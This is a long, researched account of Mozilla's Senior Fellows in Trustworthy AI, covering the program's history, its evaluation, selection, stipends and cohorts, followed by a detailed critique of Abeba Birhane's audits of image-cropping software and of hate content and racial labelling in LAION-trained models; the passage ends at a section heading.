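# Mozilla's Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI: how the program began, whom it chose and what they produced

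## Why Mozilla rebuilt its senior fellowships, and whom it named in 2022

Mozilla's Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI are experienced researchers, technologists and activists whom the Mozilla Foundation pays to pursue a project of their own and advise on Mozilla's work. The Foundation named the first group in March 2022: Abeba Birhane, Amber Sinha, Apryl Williams, Bogdana Rakova, Lori Regattieri and Neema Iyer. Their subjects included AI training data, dating apps, climate politics and the ownership of personal data.

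The Foundation is a US nonprofit that owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. It also runs research, campaigns, grants and fellowships, which Mozilla calls "movement building."

### From internet health to trustworthy AI

For some years, Mozilla's movement building aimed for "internet health," its phrase for an internet that stays open, accessible and good for its users. Byrd and Rankin (2021), in *Preface*, a Mozilla-published history of the fellowships, date the commitment to 2016, when the Foundation reorganized around that goal.

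The theme soon changed. In the second half of 2018, according to a planning archive on Mozilla's wiki, staff drafted five to ten candidate goals, tested them with partners and at the annual Mozilla Festival, and discussed the result with the board in November. An early name for the chosen goal was "better machine decision making." By 2019 it had become "trustworthy AI," and Mozilla planned to give it about 60% of its movement-building program resources over the next few years. Mozilla took the term from a European expert group and defines it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust," meaning technology that considers accountability, human agency, and individual and collective well-being.

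Mozilla argued for the change in December 2020, when it published the white paper *Creating Trustworthy AI*, by drawing an analogy with its early work on the web. When Mozilla began in 1998, the growth of the web was shaping the future of computing, so it worked on web standards and a browser. By 2020, Mozilla argued, data, algorithms and sensors were shaping that future, and the question of how to keep the web open had become whether people controlled what happened to their data. Mozilla said it spent more than $20 million a year on movement building.

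In interviews in early 2021, some funders of that work told outside evaluators that the new theme meant little to them because "Mozilla doesn't use AI," and that internet health had been the stronger and more distinctive idea. Others saw the change as another turn in what Mozilla reported as a "pattern of zigzagging."

### Senior fellows before 2022

In 2011, Mozilla partnered with the Knight Foundation to place its first fellows, who were technologists, in newsrooms. Fellowships in science and education followed. In 2015, Mozilla and the Ford Foundation launched the Open Web Fellows program, which placed fellows for ten months in civil society organizations that needed technical help. The partners had expected modest interest, but Mozilla's *Open Web Fellows*, a report on the first year, records 553 applications from 87 countries for six places.

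By 2017 Mozilla was choosing fellows more for the person than for the organization that would host them. Staff later said that this attracted strong applicants but that the program lost track of its goal. Many of the new fellows were researchers who did good work alone but were not well placed to advance a movement. Mozilla then added a third kind of fellowship, alongside the hosted and independent ones, for people further along in their careers. It put these senior fellows in charge of guiding whole programs, such as Responsible Computer Science (from 2018), which worked to add ethics to undergraduate computing courses, and the Data Futures Lab (from 2020). They also helped staff understand the field and choose less experienced fellows. Some had the title Fellow in Residence instead.

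Renée DiResta, who studies how conspiracy theories spread on social media, was a Mozilla fellow by 2018. Frontline's *Renee DiResta* (2018), the transcript of a television interview from May of that year, introduces her as a fellow in media, misinformation and trust. When Mozilla (2018) announced 25 new fellows that August, on terms of 10 to 12 months, it listed DiResta separately as a current fellow who would work closely with one of Mozilla's own teams. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who helped build YouTube's recommendation algorithm and later criticized it, received his fellowship in July 2019, according to the timeline in Mozilla's *YouTube*. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who works on auditing AI systems, describes herself as a former "Senior Trustworthy AI Fellow," almost the same title that the 2022 group held.

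So Mozilla had senior fellows besides the group it named in 2022, including at least one with "trustworthy AI" in her title. Mozilla's description of the six as its first senior cohort "in this form" is consistent with this. In Mozilla's *Seeking Bold Public Interest Technologists* (2024), the program officer Koliwe Majama said the senior program was six years old, which puts its start in 2018, the year of the DiResta interview. The 2022 group was new in that Mozilla recruited its members through an open call and meant them to work together.

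### What the evaluators heard

Two new managers ordered the review that led to the open call. J. Bob Alotta, who had led the Astraea Lesbian Foundation for Justice, became Mozilla's vice president of global programs in November 2019. Alotta recruited Hanan Elmasu, a human rights lawyer, to direct the fellowships and awards in August 2020. In October, Mozilla launched another fellowship, Tech + Society, which placed technologists in local civil society groups. The next month, Alotta and Elmasu commissioned Simply Secure, a design research organization since renamed Superbloom, to evaluate five years of the program, and they paused most of its activities during the evaluation. The evaluation took nearly a year, though Elmasu had expected it to take a couple of months.

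Simply Secure's evaluation covered the period from the beginning of 2016 to mid-2020. Mozilla's *Evaluation Process* (2021) reports 47 anonymous interviews and 84 responses to three surveys: 62 from fellows and award winners, 15 from the wider Mozilla community and 7 from host organizations. The interviewee groups listed in the same chapter add up to 52, the total that Byrd and Rankin's history also gives, so some people may have been counted in two groups.

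Most participants liked the program, and many told the evaluators that it had changed their lives. But Byrd and Rankin (2021) report in *Executive Summary* a general complaint from people inside and outside Mozilla, who saw no consistent strategy behind the fellowships. They add that the period under review spanned three strategic plans.

The senior fellowships drew particular complaints, beginning with how fellows were chosen. Staff told the evaluators that the Foundation's leaders would ask for specific senior appointments, and that the people who had to carry out these decisions often did not understand them. Vacancies added to the problem. When Mozilla published the findings, it acknowledged that the fellowship program had neither a vice president nor a director for about 40% of the period.

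In Mozilla's *Program Structure* (2021), Simply Secure reports that other fellows had "a strong sense of favoritism," especially about senior fellows and Fellows in Residence, and quotes a question that was going around: "What do Senior Fellows even do?" A funder was also puzzled about how these fellows fitted into Mozilla's wider goals. Several senior fellows were running programs, but evidently not everyone who worked with them knew that.

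The senior fellows also had complaints. Mozilla appointed them one at a time, so they often had no cohort, and they felt they had missed the "full" fellowship. They also thought Mozilla was wasting them by not having them mentor less experienced fellows, and other interviewees agreed.

Fellows also often called a term of 10 to 12 months too short for meaningful change. Some said they had to start planning their next job six months before the end, which leaves only four months of undivided attention in a 10-month fellowship. Participants thought two years might work better, with the first year for building something and making connections and the second for refining it and tracking whether it had succeeded. This complaint probably applied less to senior fellows, since Mozilla's *Overview of Fellowships vs Awards* lists terms of 12 to 24 months or more for fellows outside the cohorts.

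All of these findings come from a small sample. Simply Secure interviewed 47 people, 32 of them in North America. Only 18 were fellows, and the list of interviewees does not separate senior fellows from the rest. The evaluators acknowledge in Mozilla's *Participant Experience* (2021) that their sample was not representative across tracks and years, though they add that people from different programs mostly told similar stories. A sense of favoritism can do real damage to a program even if every appointment was deserved.

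Superbloom's *Reflections on the Mozilla Fellowships and Awards Impact Evaluation* discloses that the evaluators had worked with Mozilla on earlier projects and that their executive director had mentored one of Mozilla's 2016 fellows. The Ford Foundation, Mozilla's partner in the Open Web Fellows, paid for the study. Such ties would normally make an evaluator kinder, so the harsh passages on senior fellows are, if anything, easier to believe.

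Not every later change was a consequence of the evaluation, though. In an interview that Byrd and Rankin published as *Management Response* (2021), Alotta described the study partly as a way to "validate decision making" and said it supported changes the team had already made.

### The open call

Elmasu opened recruitment for the 2022 senior fellows shortly before the evaluation came out on October 4, 2021. Her call for Mozilla asked for experts on bias, transparency and data governance. It also defined the role, which was overdue: a senior fellow is a person with a significant body of work on an issue who uses the fellowship to advance that work and to help guide Mozilla's. When the findings appeared, Elmasu listed what Mozilla had already done differently in this round:

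- Mozilla wrote a job description for senior fellows for the first time and opened up the process, to remove what Elmasu called the "opacity" of earlier recruitment.
- Several Mozilla teams drafted the role descriptions together with current and former fellows.
- Mozilla tied the subject areas directly to its own goals, so that applicants could see how the roles fitted its strategy.
- Applicants could suggest the timeline of their fellowship.
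- The senior fellows would form a cohort, working toward similar goals and learning from each other.

The Foundation also promised changes for everyone it funded. Elmasu said her team was preparing an alumni program, better support during and after fellowships, and more technical and communications staff. Alotta added that Mozilla would still bring in fellows individually but would now view them as a cohort, whatever kind of fellowship they held.

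These measures address the complaints about selection, isolation and unclear purpose fairly directly. *Key Opportunities*, the closing chapter that Byrd and Rankin (2021) wrote with Simply Secure, lists 12 recommendations, several of which mention former fellows mentoring new ones. But Elmasu's list of changes leaves out mentoring, including the suggestion that senior fellows mentor junior ones while still in post.

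### The fellows named in March 2022

Mozilla announced the six for terms of "up to two years" and presented them at that year's Mozilla Festival, where MozFest's *Mozilla Senior Fellows Panel* (2022) aimed to find collaborators. The older model continued, and Raji, Anouk Ruhaak and Crystal Lee were still senior fellows at that point. Ruhaak worked within the Data Futures Lab, and Lee led the Responsible Computer Science Challenge.

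Four of the six lived outside the United States. That was a reasonable response to another of the evaluation's findings, that some participants from the Global South had described the program as too centered on the US. Mozilla had already counted one of the six, Iyer, among its fellows and awardees by December 2020.

Mozilla announced the projects below in March 2022. The terms come from its later list, *Senior Fellows*. Where Mozilla gave two countries for the same person, the second is in brackets.

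| Fellow | Country | Background | Project as announced | Term as later listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abeba Birhane | Ireland (Ethiopia) | Cognitive scientist who studies computational models and datasets | Audit widely used datasets; explore ways to clean and govern large ones | 2022–2023 |
| Amber Sinha | India | Studied law; executive director of the Centre for Internet and Society | Propose regulation based on post facto adequation, the standard that recorded reasons must be able to support an automated decision afterwards | 2022–2024 |
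| Apryl Williams | United States | Scholar of technology and race; assistant professor at the University of Michigan | Reduce harm from racialized algorithms on dating platforms | 2022–2024 |
| Bogdana Rakova | United States (Bulgaria) | Engineer; former research manager in Accenture's Responsible AI team | Use computational contracts, agreements that software can process, to make consumer technology more transparent | 2022–2024 |
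| Lori Regattieri | Brazil | Digital strategist for grassroots movements; PhD in communication and culture | Explore how AI shifts debate and power in the climate crisis, and possible reparations | 2023–2024 |
| Neema Iyer | Germany (Uganda) | Artist and technologist; founder of Pollicy, a feminist civic technology collective in Kampala | Write practical guidance for organizations that want to pool data and strengthen ownership of it | 2022 |
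| Brandi Geurkink (policy) | Germany | Campaigner; former senior manager of advocacy at Mozilla | Explore data donations as a method of AI activism and a basis for policy | 2022–2024 |

In the announcement, Mozilla named six Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI and one Senior Fellow in Policy, Geurkink. She had recently left Mozilla's staff, where she created YouTube Regrets, an investigation of YouTube's recommendations that used reports and data from tens of thousands of users. During the fellowship she also advised the organization Reset Tech and held a research fellowship with a US foundation, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Brandi Geurkink*.

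Mozilla did not explain in the announcement how it had chosen her. It had not yet opened its call for a larger group of policy fellows, which it planned for that spring. She may have come through the 2021 call like the others. But she was a recent employee, and similar appointments with no stated procedure had puzzled staff and fellows before. Mozilla could easily have added a sentence explaining how she was chosen.

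The fellows' terms are listed by year, without months, so Birhane's "2022–2023" could mean anything from ten months to nearly two years. Of the six fellows in trustworthy AI, only the entries for Sinha, Williams and Rakova fit a two-year term from March 2022. Regattieri's begins in 2023, although Mozilla had announced her with the rest and wrote in its call for the policy fellows (Mozilla, 2022) that the trustworthy AI group had begun in March 2022. Either she started late or one of the two dates is wrong.

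Iyer's entry shows a single year, and Mozilla gives no reason. Applicants could propose their own timelines, so she may have planned a short fellowship, or she may have left early. Her project also differs from the one announced, which was to write guidance on shared data. The later list describes her as examining what redress social media platforms offer to African women who face gender-based violence online.

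## Seniority, length, money and selection compared with other Mozilla fellowships

The senior fellowship differed from Mozilla's ordinary ones in several ways, including the freedom to propose a timeline. The table compares the main terms. Those for the ordinary fellowships come from Mozilla's 2019 call, a version of it with pay details that the website Opportunities for Africans reposted, and Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowships Frequently Asked Questions*, written for applicants in about 2020. The senior fellowship has two columns because Mozilla published far more about the 2024 round than about the 2022 one. The 2024 rules may not have applied to the first six fellows.

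| | Ordinary fellows, about 2019–2021 | Senior fellows named in 2022 | Senior fellows, 2024 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Domain expertise and a record of success; no degree required | A "significant body of work" on an issue | Domain expertise and past contributions to the field; no degree required |
| Length | 10 months in the 2019 call; one to two years in Tech + Society | Up to two years | 12 to 24 months |
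| Hours | Full time as a rule | Not published | Full time or half time |
| Stipend | $60,000 for 10 months (researchers and technology activists, 2019) | Not published | $100,000 a year at full time |
| Supplements | Possible help with health care, childcare, travel, equipment and project costs | Not published | Money for personal well-being, travel and project costs |
| Selection | Two-part application, review, interviews, reference checks | Open call; later steps not published | Two-part application, internal and external review, interviews |

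### Seniority and length

Mozilla also expected its ordinary fellows to be domain experts, so the title "senior" suggests a bigger difference in expertise than there was. Mozilla told both kinds of applicant, in the same words, that it had no "educational or experience prerequisite," which is hard to reconcile with a 2024 call for "experienced practitioners."

Senior fellows differed more clearly from ordinary fellows in standing and role. Mozilla wanted ordinary fellows to have "an eagerness to share and learn new skills." In 2024 it wanted senior applicants who already had strong reach in their communities, a network of partners and public speaking experience. Since the 2021 call, it had also expected senior fellows to help guide Mozilla's own work.

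The senior title depended little on academic rank. Tarcizio Silva and Sayash Kapoor became senior fellows in later rounds while still working on doctorates. Silva had written a book on algorithmic racism, and Kapoor had co-written *AI Snake Oil*, about exaggerated claims for AI.

The 2022 senior fellows could stay for two years, compared with 10 to 12 months in Mozilla's earlier cohorts. The longer term addressed the complaint that terms were too short. Fellows outside the cohorts already had long terms, and in the Tech + Society program Mozilla expected most fellows to stay for the full two years. Senior fellows could now have both a long term and a cohort.

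By 2024 senior fellows could also work half time, which probably mattered as much. In 2019 Mozilla had wanted nearly full-time work, though it allowed fellows to teach a class or do a little consulting and encouraged scientists to spend up to a fifth of their time on research in their own specialty. It also expected fellows to attend gatherings in London, Berlin and Toronto. People with a significant body of work often already have a professorship or run an organization, and a senior fellow working 20 hours a week from home could keep doing that job. Twenty-four months at half time cost Mozilla the same basic stipend as 12 months at full time.

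### Money

In 2024 Mozilla offered senior fellows $100,000 a year for full-time work, or about $8,300 a month. That was about 39% more per month than the 2019 stipend, which was $60,000 for 10 months, or $6,000 a month. Inflation accounts for more than half of the increase, since US consumer prices rose by over a fifth in those five years.

The full packages were probably closer in value than the stipends. By the Mozilla Foundation's figures, fellowships that ended in 2019 cost an average of $117,000 each in stipend and supplements, with a range of $30,000 to more than $150,000. This average covers earlier rounds and may include people on long individual terms, so it is not directly comparable to the $60,000 stipend. But it shows that Mozilla was spending well over $60,000 on many fellows before it rebuilt the senior program. For 2024, Mozilla promised supplements without giving amounts,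 so the total for that round is unknown.

Ordinary fellowship stipends had varied with the type of fellowship, the hours and the place where the fellow worked. In 2024 Mozilla offered one rate worldwide and warned that it might be "higher or lower than a local market." A stipend of $100,000 goes much further in Nairobi than in San Francisco, so the single rate may have been the most generous part of the offer for the applicants Mozilla wanted from East Africa, Brazil and India. Fellows paid their own taxes.

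The amount Mozilla paid the six fellows of 2022 is unknown. Neither the Mozilla Foundation's *Call for Senior Fellows* nor its announcement of the six gives a figure. The call referred applicants to a job description, and a similar document for another senior post suggests a reason for the lack of a public figure. In *Senior Computer Science Fellow*, an undated advertisement for two people to work on computing education, the Mozilla Foundation offered only "a competitive stipend." It said it was reviewing its fellowship stipends and hoped to publish more in future, and that candidates could ask about pay at interview. It also offered fellows in the United States and Canada a place in its health plan, which ordinary fellows did not get.

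### What fellows owed in return

Under the 2024 rules, a senior fellow's main duty was to propose, design and carry out an independent project. Each fellow had to begin with a work plan that set out objectives and outputs, then speak regularly with a program officer and submit reports, including a final one with a budget. The result could be a paper, a book, a conference or something else. Mozilla required fellows to document their work as they went and release it under an open license so that others could reuse it. Half-time fellows had to take part in the cohort too.

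Like ordinary fellows, senior fellows had to license their work openly, attend events and report to a program officer. But Mozilla also expected senior fellows to contribute to its efforts to put pressure on technology companies and promote new regulation.

That expectation came with a restriction that projects could not include lobbying, voter registration or election campaigning. US law bars charities such as the Mozilla Foundation from election campaigns and limits their lobbying. For someone whose subject is regulation, lobbying is not easy to separate from other policy work. If the rule already applied to earlier fellows, it cannot have ruled out all contact with lawmakers, since Mozilla publicly praised Regattieri for meeting Brazilian policymakers about an internet bill.

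### The policy fellows and the 2023 review

Mozilla recruited its second senior cohort, this time in technology policy, through an open call in 2022. The Mozilla Foundation asked for expertise in Africa, Brazil, the European Union or the United States. It announced five fellows in January 2023, again for up to two years. The release is dated "Monday, January 9, 2022," but the year is a misprint. January 9 was a Sunday in 2022, and the foundation wrote in the same release that the trustworthy AI fellows were "already a year into their work."

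The five were:

- Jasmine McNealy, a US lawyer and scholar, who studied how AI affects rural communities.
- Julia Keserű, the head of The Engine Room, a group that helps activists use data. She asked whether the principle of bodily integrity, familiar from health care, could guide the regulation of technology.
- Kristophina Shilongo, a Namibian researcher, who worked on public participation in African AI policy.
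- Lucy Purdon, a former policy director at Privacy International, who studied online advertising aimed at women.
- Tarcizio Silva, who worked on AI and racial justice in Brazil. Mozilla had earlier placed him with a Brazilian organization as a Tech + Society fellow, so it was possible to move up from a hosted fellowship to a senior one.

Mozilla reviewed both cohorts in *Collaboration and Impact on Trustworthy AI*. *Learning and Impact*, a Mozilla Foundation index of program news, dates the review to September 27, 2023, and lists Koliwe Majama and Jaselle Edward-Gill as its authors. Majama was the program's senior officer, so staff were partly reviewing their own work.

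In the review, the Mozilla Foundation credits the fellows with "an indelible mark on the AI landscape." As evidence, it lists papers, a forthcoming book, opinion pieces in outlets such as WIRED, talks, workshops and policy proposals by 11 fellows, including Geurkink. It leaves out Iyer without giving a reason. It lists Birhane as a former fellow, so her fellowship lasted at most about 18 months.

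This record lists activities, but Mozilla's guidance to ordinary applicants set a higher standard, defining impact as "a demonstrable effect, change or benefit, beyond academia." An opinion piece or a lecture might lead to such a change, but Majama and Edward-Gill do not report whether any company or legislature acted differently as a result. They list a few activities that come closer to that definition, such as Rakova's mentoring of startups, but report no outcomes for these either. However, 18 months is very little time to change a law.

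They also leave out what the fellows would have done without Mozilla's money. This matters more for a senior program than a junior one, because people with a significant body of work were likely to go on publishing and speaking anyway. A long list of publications is therefore weak evidence that the fellowship made a difference.

### How Mozilla chose its senior fellows

Mozilla has published little about how it assessed applications for the 2022 places. Mozilla Foundation's March 2022 announcement, *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected to Help Fuel the Movement*, does not give the number of applicants, name any reviewers or describe the stages of selection. The open call let anyone apply, but it dealt with only half of the complaint about opaque appointments, because outsiders still could not see how Mozilla decided.

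The 2024 round was much more transparent. On March 28 the Mozilla Foundation (2024) invited applications for up to 10 places. Applicants had to register by April 17 and submit a full application by May 6. They proposed a project on one or more of seven broad questions, ranging from bias in datasets to the enforcement of AI laws. Mozilla preferred projects with a clear social justice purpose and fellows who lived in the region they studied. Applications had to be in English, but Mozilla encouraged applicants to use translation tools and promised to judge their ideas, not their language.

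Staff and outside experts were to review the applications between June and August. The Mozilla Foundation named 11 staff reviewers and four external ones: Otto Saki of the Ford Foundation, Elizabeth Eagen of Cornell University, Camille François of Columbia University, and Regattieri. Birhane was one of the staff reviewers, so two of the six fellows from 2022 helped choose their successors. When it named the reviewers, Mozilla dated Regattieri's fellowship 2022–2023, which suggests that its later list is wrong to give 2023–2024.

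An internal team then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Mozilla argued that the external panel "adds objectivity" to the process. It probably added some, but one panelist was a former fellow, another worked for a longtime funder of Mozilla's fellowships, and the interviews stayed in-house. Still, applicants in 2024 could find out who was reading the applications.

### The 2024 cohort and the staff cuts

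Mozilla planned to answer applicants in October 2024 and start the fellowships in November. At the beginning of November, the Foundation announced that it was cutting 30% of its staff. Its spokesman, Brandon Borrman, said this meant "ending some of the work we have historically pursued," as Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024) reported. The Foundation closed its advocacy division, although Borrman insisted in Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024) that advocacy was still central to its work. It also closed Global Programs, the division that Alotta had led when Mozilla rebuilt the senior fellowships. Global Programs included the fellowships unit, according to It's FOSS's *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down*.

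A new group of senior fellows appeared anyway. Roya Pakzad, who works on technology and human rights, posted on January 31, 2025, that she was happy to be part of the cohort. Mozilla Foundation's *Shaping the Future*, a collection of predictions for that year, presented seven "2025 Senior Fellows." Shilongo came from the policy cohort, and the other six were new: Pakzad, Kapoor, Esra'a Al Shafei, Louis Barclay, Christo Buschek and Paz Peña.

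Their projects closely matched the 2024 call. Pakzad planned to build a dataset and a web platform for testing AI systems that serve refugees and migrants in their own languages, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Roya Pakzad*. Mozilla Foundation's *Paz Peña* describes Peña's plan to study the social and environmental effects of AI data centers. Kapoor's project was to challenge misconceptions in the US debate about AI safety, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Sayash Kapoor*.

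Mozilla does not say that these six came through the 2024 call, but their title and the timing make it very likely. Six is fewer than the "up to 10" Mozilla advertised. The cuts may have reduced the number, or Mozilla may simply have chosen six.

The program survived the layoffs. The August 2025 version of Mozilla Foundation's *What We Fund* still listed the Senior Fellowship and Tech + Society as current. Mozilla had moved several other grant programs to a list of past ones, including the Data Futures Lab and a fund that helped former fellows work together, though some of those may have ended before the layoffs.

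### One program with two tracks

By then Mozilla was already merging its fellowships. In August 2025, Mozilla Foundation's *People-powered action* put that year's 17 "Mozilla Fellows" in a single list, made up of the six new senior fellows, Shilongo and 10 Tech + Society fellows. Mozilla had matched the Tech + Society fellows with civil society organizations for 18 months, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Introducing 2024 Tech and Society Fellowship Cohort*.

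The merger went further in the next round. Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offers up to 10 places in one program with two tracks:

- **Embedded fellows** are "rising technologists" who have done good work locally but are not yet widely known. Each designs a project around a problem that a host organization has identified. There are seven hosts, among them the investigative group Bellingcat. Mozilla pays a $75,000 stipend and adds a $25,000 project budget.
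- **Independent fellows** are "recognized innovators" who set their own projects. They receive a $100,000 stipend and the same project budget.

The independent track is essentially the senior fellowship under another name, with the same stipend as in 2024. But "trustworthy AI" is no longer the theme. The six focus areas include auditing AI systems, privacy, climate justice and creators' rights. Candidates must now be nominated, by themselves or by others, and then submit a letter of intent and a full application.

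Mozilla also asks for projects that fellows can finish in 12 months. This is a step backward, because the old complaint about short terms is likely to return if independent fellows get only one year.

Money does not look like the immediate constraint. The Ford Foundation's grants database entry, *Mozilla Foundation*, lists $3 million in core support for the fellowships from August 2025 to July 2028, or about $1 million a year. Stipends and project budgets for 10 fellows would cost between $1 million and $1.25 million, depending on the mix of tracks. Ford's grant could cover at least 80% of those costs if Mozilla ran a full round every year and spent none of the grant on staff.

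Mozilla closed nominations on January 30, 2026, and promised to announce the new fellows in June. In late July, the Mozilla Foundation's main page about the program, *Supporting tech's next leaders*, still listed only fellows from 2025, and that list had shrunk to Shilongo and the 10 Tech + Society fellows.

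## Projects on biased data and platforms: Birhane, Williams and Regattieri

Later in 2022, after the senior fellows had drawn up work plans, the Mozilla Foundation described their projects in more detail. Birhane was to audit training data and image-cropping software, Williams to write a book about racism in online dating, and Regattieri to launch a media platform for Brazil's climate movement. Birhane and Williams finished their main work, though parts of both projects began before the fellowship. It is less clear what became of Regattieri's platform.

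### Birhane's audit of image cropping

Social media sites often crop a large photo to make a preview. In 2020, Twitter users began posting tall images with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell at the other. The preview appeared to favor McConnell whichever man was on top, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). Mozilla planned for Birhane to publish audits of the cropping software that Twitter, Google, Apple and others used.

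Birhane had already co-written an audit, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* (Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley, 2021), which is dated December 31, 2021, two months before Mozilla announced the fellowships. In it, she gave her affiliation as University College Dublin and Lero, an Irish software research center. The Mozilla Foundation nevertheless lists the audit under her fellowship project.

This kind of software estimates where people will look first in an image and crops around that point. Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley ran 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events through the systems from Twitter, Google and Apple. In 138 cases (41%), Twitter's software cropped to the woman's body instead of her face, often because it had picked a sponsor's logo behind her as the focal point. Google's cut off part of the face in three photos and Apple's in none.

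*Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), an earlier study of Twitter's software, reports that the software cropped out the head in at most 3 of 100 photos of each gender. This result and the 41% can both be right, because Birhane and her coauthors deliberately chose photos with logos in the background, which the software was especially likely to crop badly.

They also tested the systems on race, using pairs of faces from a research collection. Birhane told Computer Vision News (2022) that Apple's and Twitter's systems favored white faces but that Google's result was inconclusive. Mozilla's profile of Birhane, however, describes all the systems as consistently favoring white people.

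Twitter had removed its cropping algorithm in May 2021, seven months before the date on the paper, largely because of the publicity around users' own tests, not because of the audit or the fellowship.

### Counting hateful text in LAION

Birhane's work on datasets belongs more clearly to the fellowship. Shandukani Mulaudzi wrote in a profile for Mozilla that the fellowship lasted 15 months and ended in May 2023. The main paper appeared the next month.

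LAION is a German nonprofit that publishes free datasets of web images paired with their alt text, the short description that a web page attaches to a picture. Developers used these datasets to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Some developers argued that size would make up for poor quality, because good data would outweigh the bad.

This line of research also began before the fellowship. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had examined LAION-400M, which holds about 400 million image-text pairs. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, compared it with a newer dataset, LAION-2B-en, which holds 2.32 billion. They proceeded in four steps:

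1. They drew 100,000 entries at random from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets. This gave them 3.2 million texts from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en.
2. They ran every text through pysentimiento, a free language-analysis program. It gave each text three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech.
3. They flagged a text if any of its three scores was above 0.5.
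4. They divided the number of flagged texts by the number sampled and called the result, as a percentage, the Hate Content Rate.

The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15%. Birhane and her coauthors published a more cautious figure of "nearly 12%", which compares the top of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the bottom of the interval for the larger one (0.341%). The larger dataset had the higher rate at every cutoff they tried, not only at 0.5.

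The Mozilla Foundation misstated this result when it publicized the paper in *As AI Companies Scale LLM Datasets, They Scale Hate Too* (2023), writing that the larger dataset has "12% more instances of hate." The larger dataset has more than six times as many, about 8 million flagged texts against 1.2 million, because it is nearly six times as large. The rate of flagged texts rose by 12 to 15%, and was still only about one in 290 in the larger dataset.

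### Does scale make data worse?

Birhane told Mozilla that "scale only degrades the datasets further." Her evidence supports a narrower claim.

The cause must lie in the material that LAION added as it grew, rather than in size alone, because a random tenth of LAION-2B-en would have about the same hate rate as the whole. LAION had also loosened its filter, which used CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares images with text, to score how well each image matched its text. The minimum score for keeping a pair was 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and her coauthors suggested the looser filter as one possible explanation and heavier use of low-quality parts of the web as another.

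The classifier is another weak point. The team's published examples include a joking plea to tell a man to burn his pants, which scored 0.517 for aggression, just enough to count as a failure. A slogan for a personalized T-shirt also failed. Such errors would matter little if they were equally common in both datasets, but they could distort the comparison if the larger one contained a higher share of such text. The team acknowledged that the classifier lacks nuance and asked others to repeat the test with different ones.

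The audit also compares only two datasets, which is not enough to support the "scaling laws" in its title. It does show that the dataset's hate rate rose when LAION expanded it, contrary to the hope that growth would dilute the problem. That is useful to know because developers usually get more data in much the same way, by taking in more of the web.

A revised version, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), was published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with Alexandra Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face as an added author. Birhane and her colleagues replaced an experiment on faces with a test of LAION's safety filter, which scores only the image. LAION recommended discarding anything that scored 0.5 or more for unsafe content. About 6% of the entries that would be discarded had text that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of those that passed. The filter caught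 a lot, but it let through violent descriptions of women attached to harmless pictures. Birhane and her colleagues recommended filtering text and images together and publishing the raw scores, so that people building a model for children's books could set a stricter limit than others.

These recommendations partly fulfilled Birhane's plan to work on dataset governance as well as audits.

### How the models labeled faces

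The experiment on faces drew the most attention. The team tested CLIP-type models that had the same design but were trained on different LAION datasets. They ran each model on 597 standardized portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same gray T-shirt, and compared each portrait with eight captions. One was "A photo of a human being." The others replaced "human being" with animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person, labels that OpenAI had used in its test of CLIP. The caption most similar to the portrait counted as the model's answer.

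In the 2023 paper, the team reported that the largest LAION-trained design, ViT-L-14, labeled 14% of Black men as criminals when trained on LAION-400M and 77.4% when trained on LAION-2B-en. For Black women, the share rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. The team warned that using other labels, wording or models, such as the smaller ViT-B designs, could easily reverse the result.

The smaller models did reverse it. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models, including three designs with separate versions trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. The table gives the share of men's portraits labeled "criminal," first by the LAION-400M version of each design and then by the LAION-2B-en version. The LAION-400M figure for Black men in ViT-L-14 differs slightly from the one in the 2023 paper.

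| Group | ViT-B-16 (small) | ViT-B-32 (small) | ViT-L-14 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

Birhane and her coauthors reported in their abstract that more data made the large model much worse and both small ones better. The Mozilla Foundation's press release, *Scaling Generative AI Datasets Disproportionately Scales Racist Outputs* (2024), omits this difference and presents the increase in racist outputs as a general rule. It also gives the increases for Black and Latino men as 65% and 69%, but these are percentage points. The relative increases were far greater, with the share for Black men rising more than sixfold.

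The gap between Black and white men is better evidence for Birhane's argument than the headline figure. In the large model, the label became far more common for white men too, but the gap still grew from 4 to 16 points. In ViT-B-32, the label became less common for everyone, but the gap grew from 10 to 46 points because the drop was much larger for white men. In ViT-B-16, the gap shrank slightly, from 26 to 23 points.

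The test is also artificial, because a model has to pick one of eight captions, seven of them insulting, and cannot answer "a man in a gray T-shirt." The percentages therefore do not predict how often a product would call someone a criminal, but they show that the models associated some faces with crime more readily than others when nothing in the photos suggested it.

### Later research and Birhane's role at Mozilla

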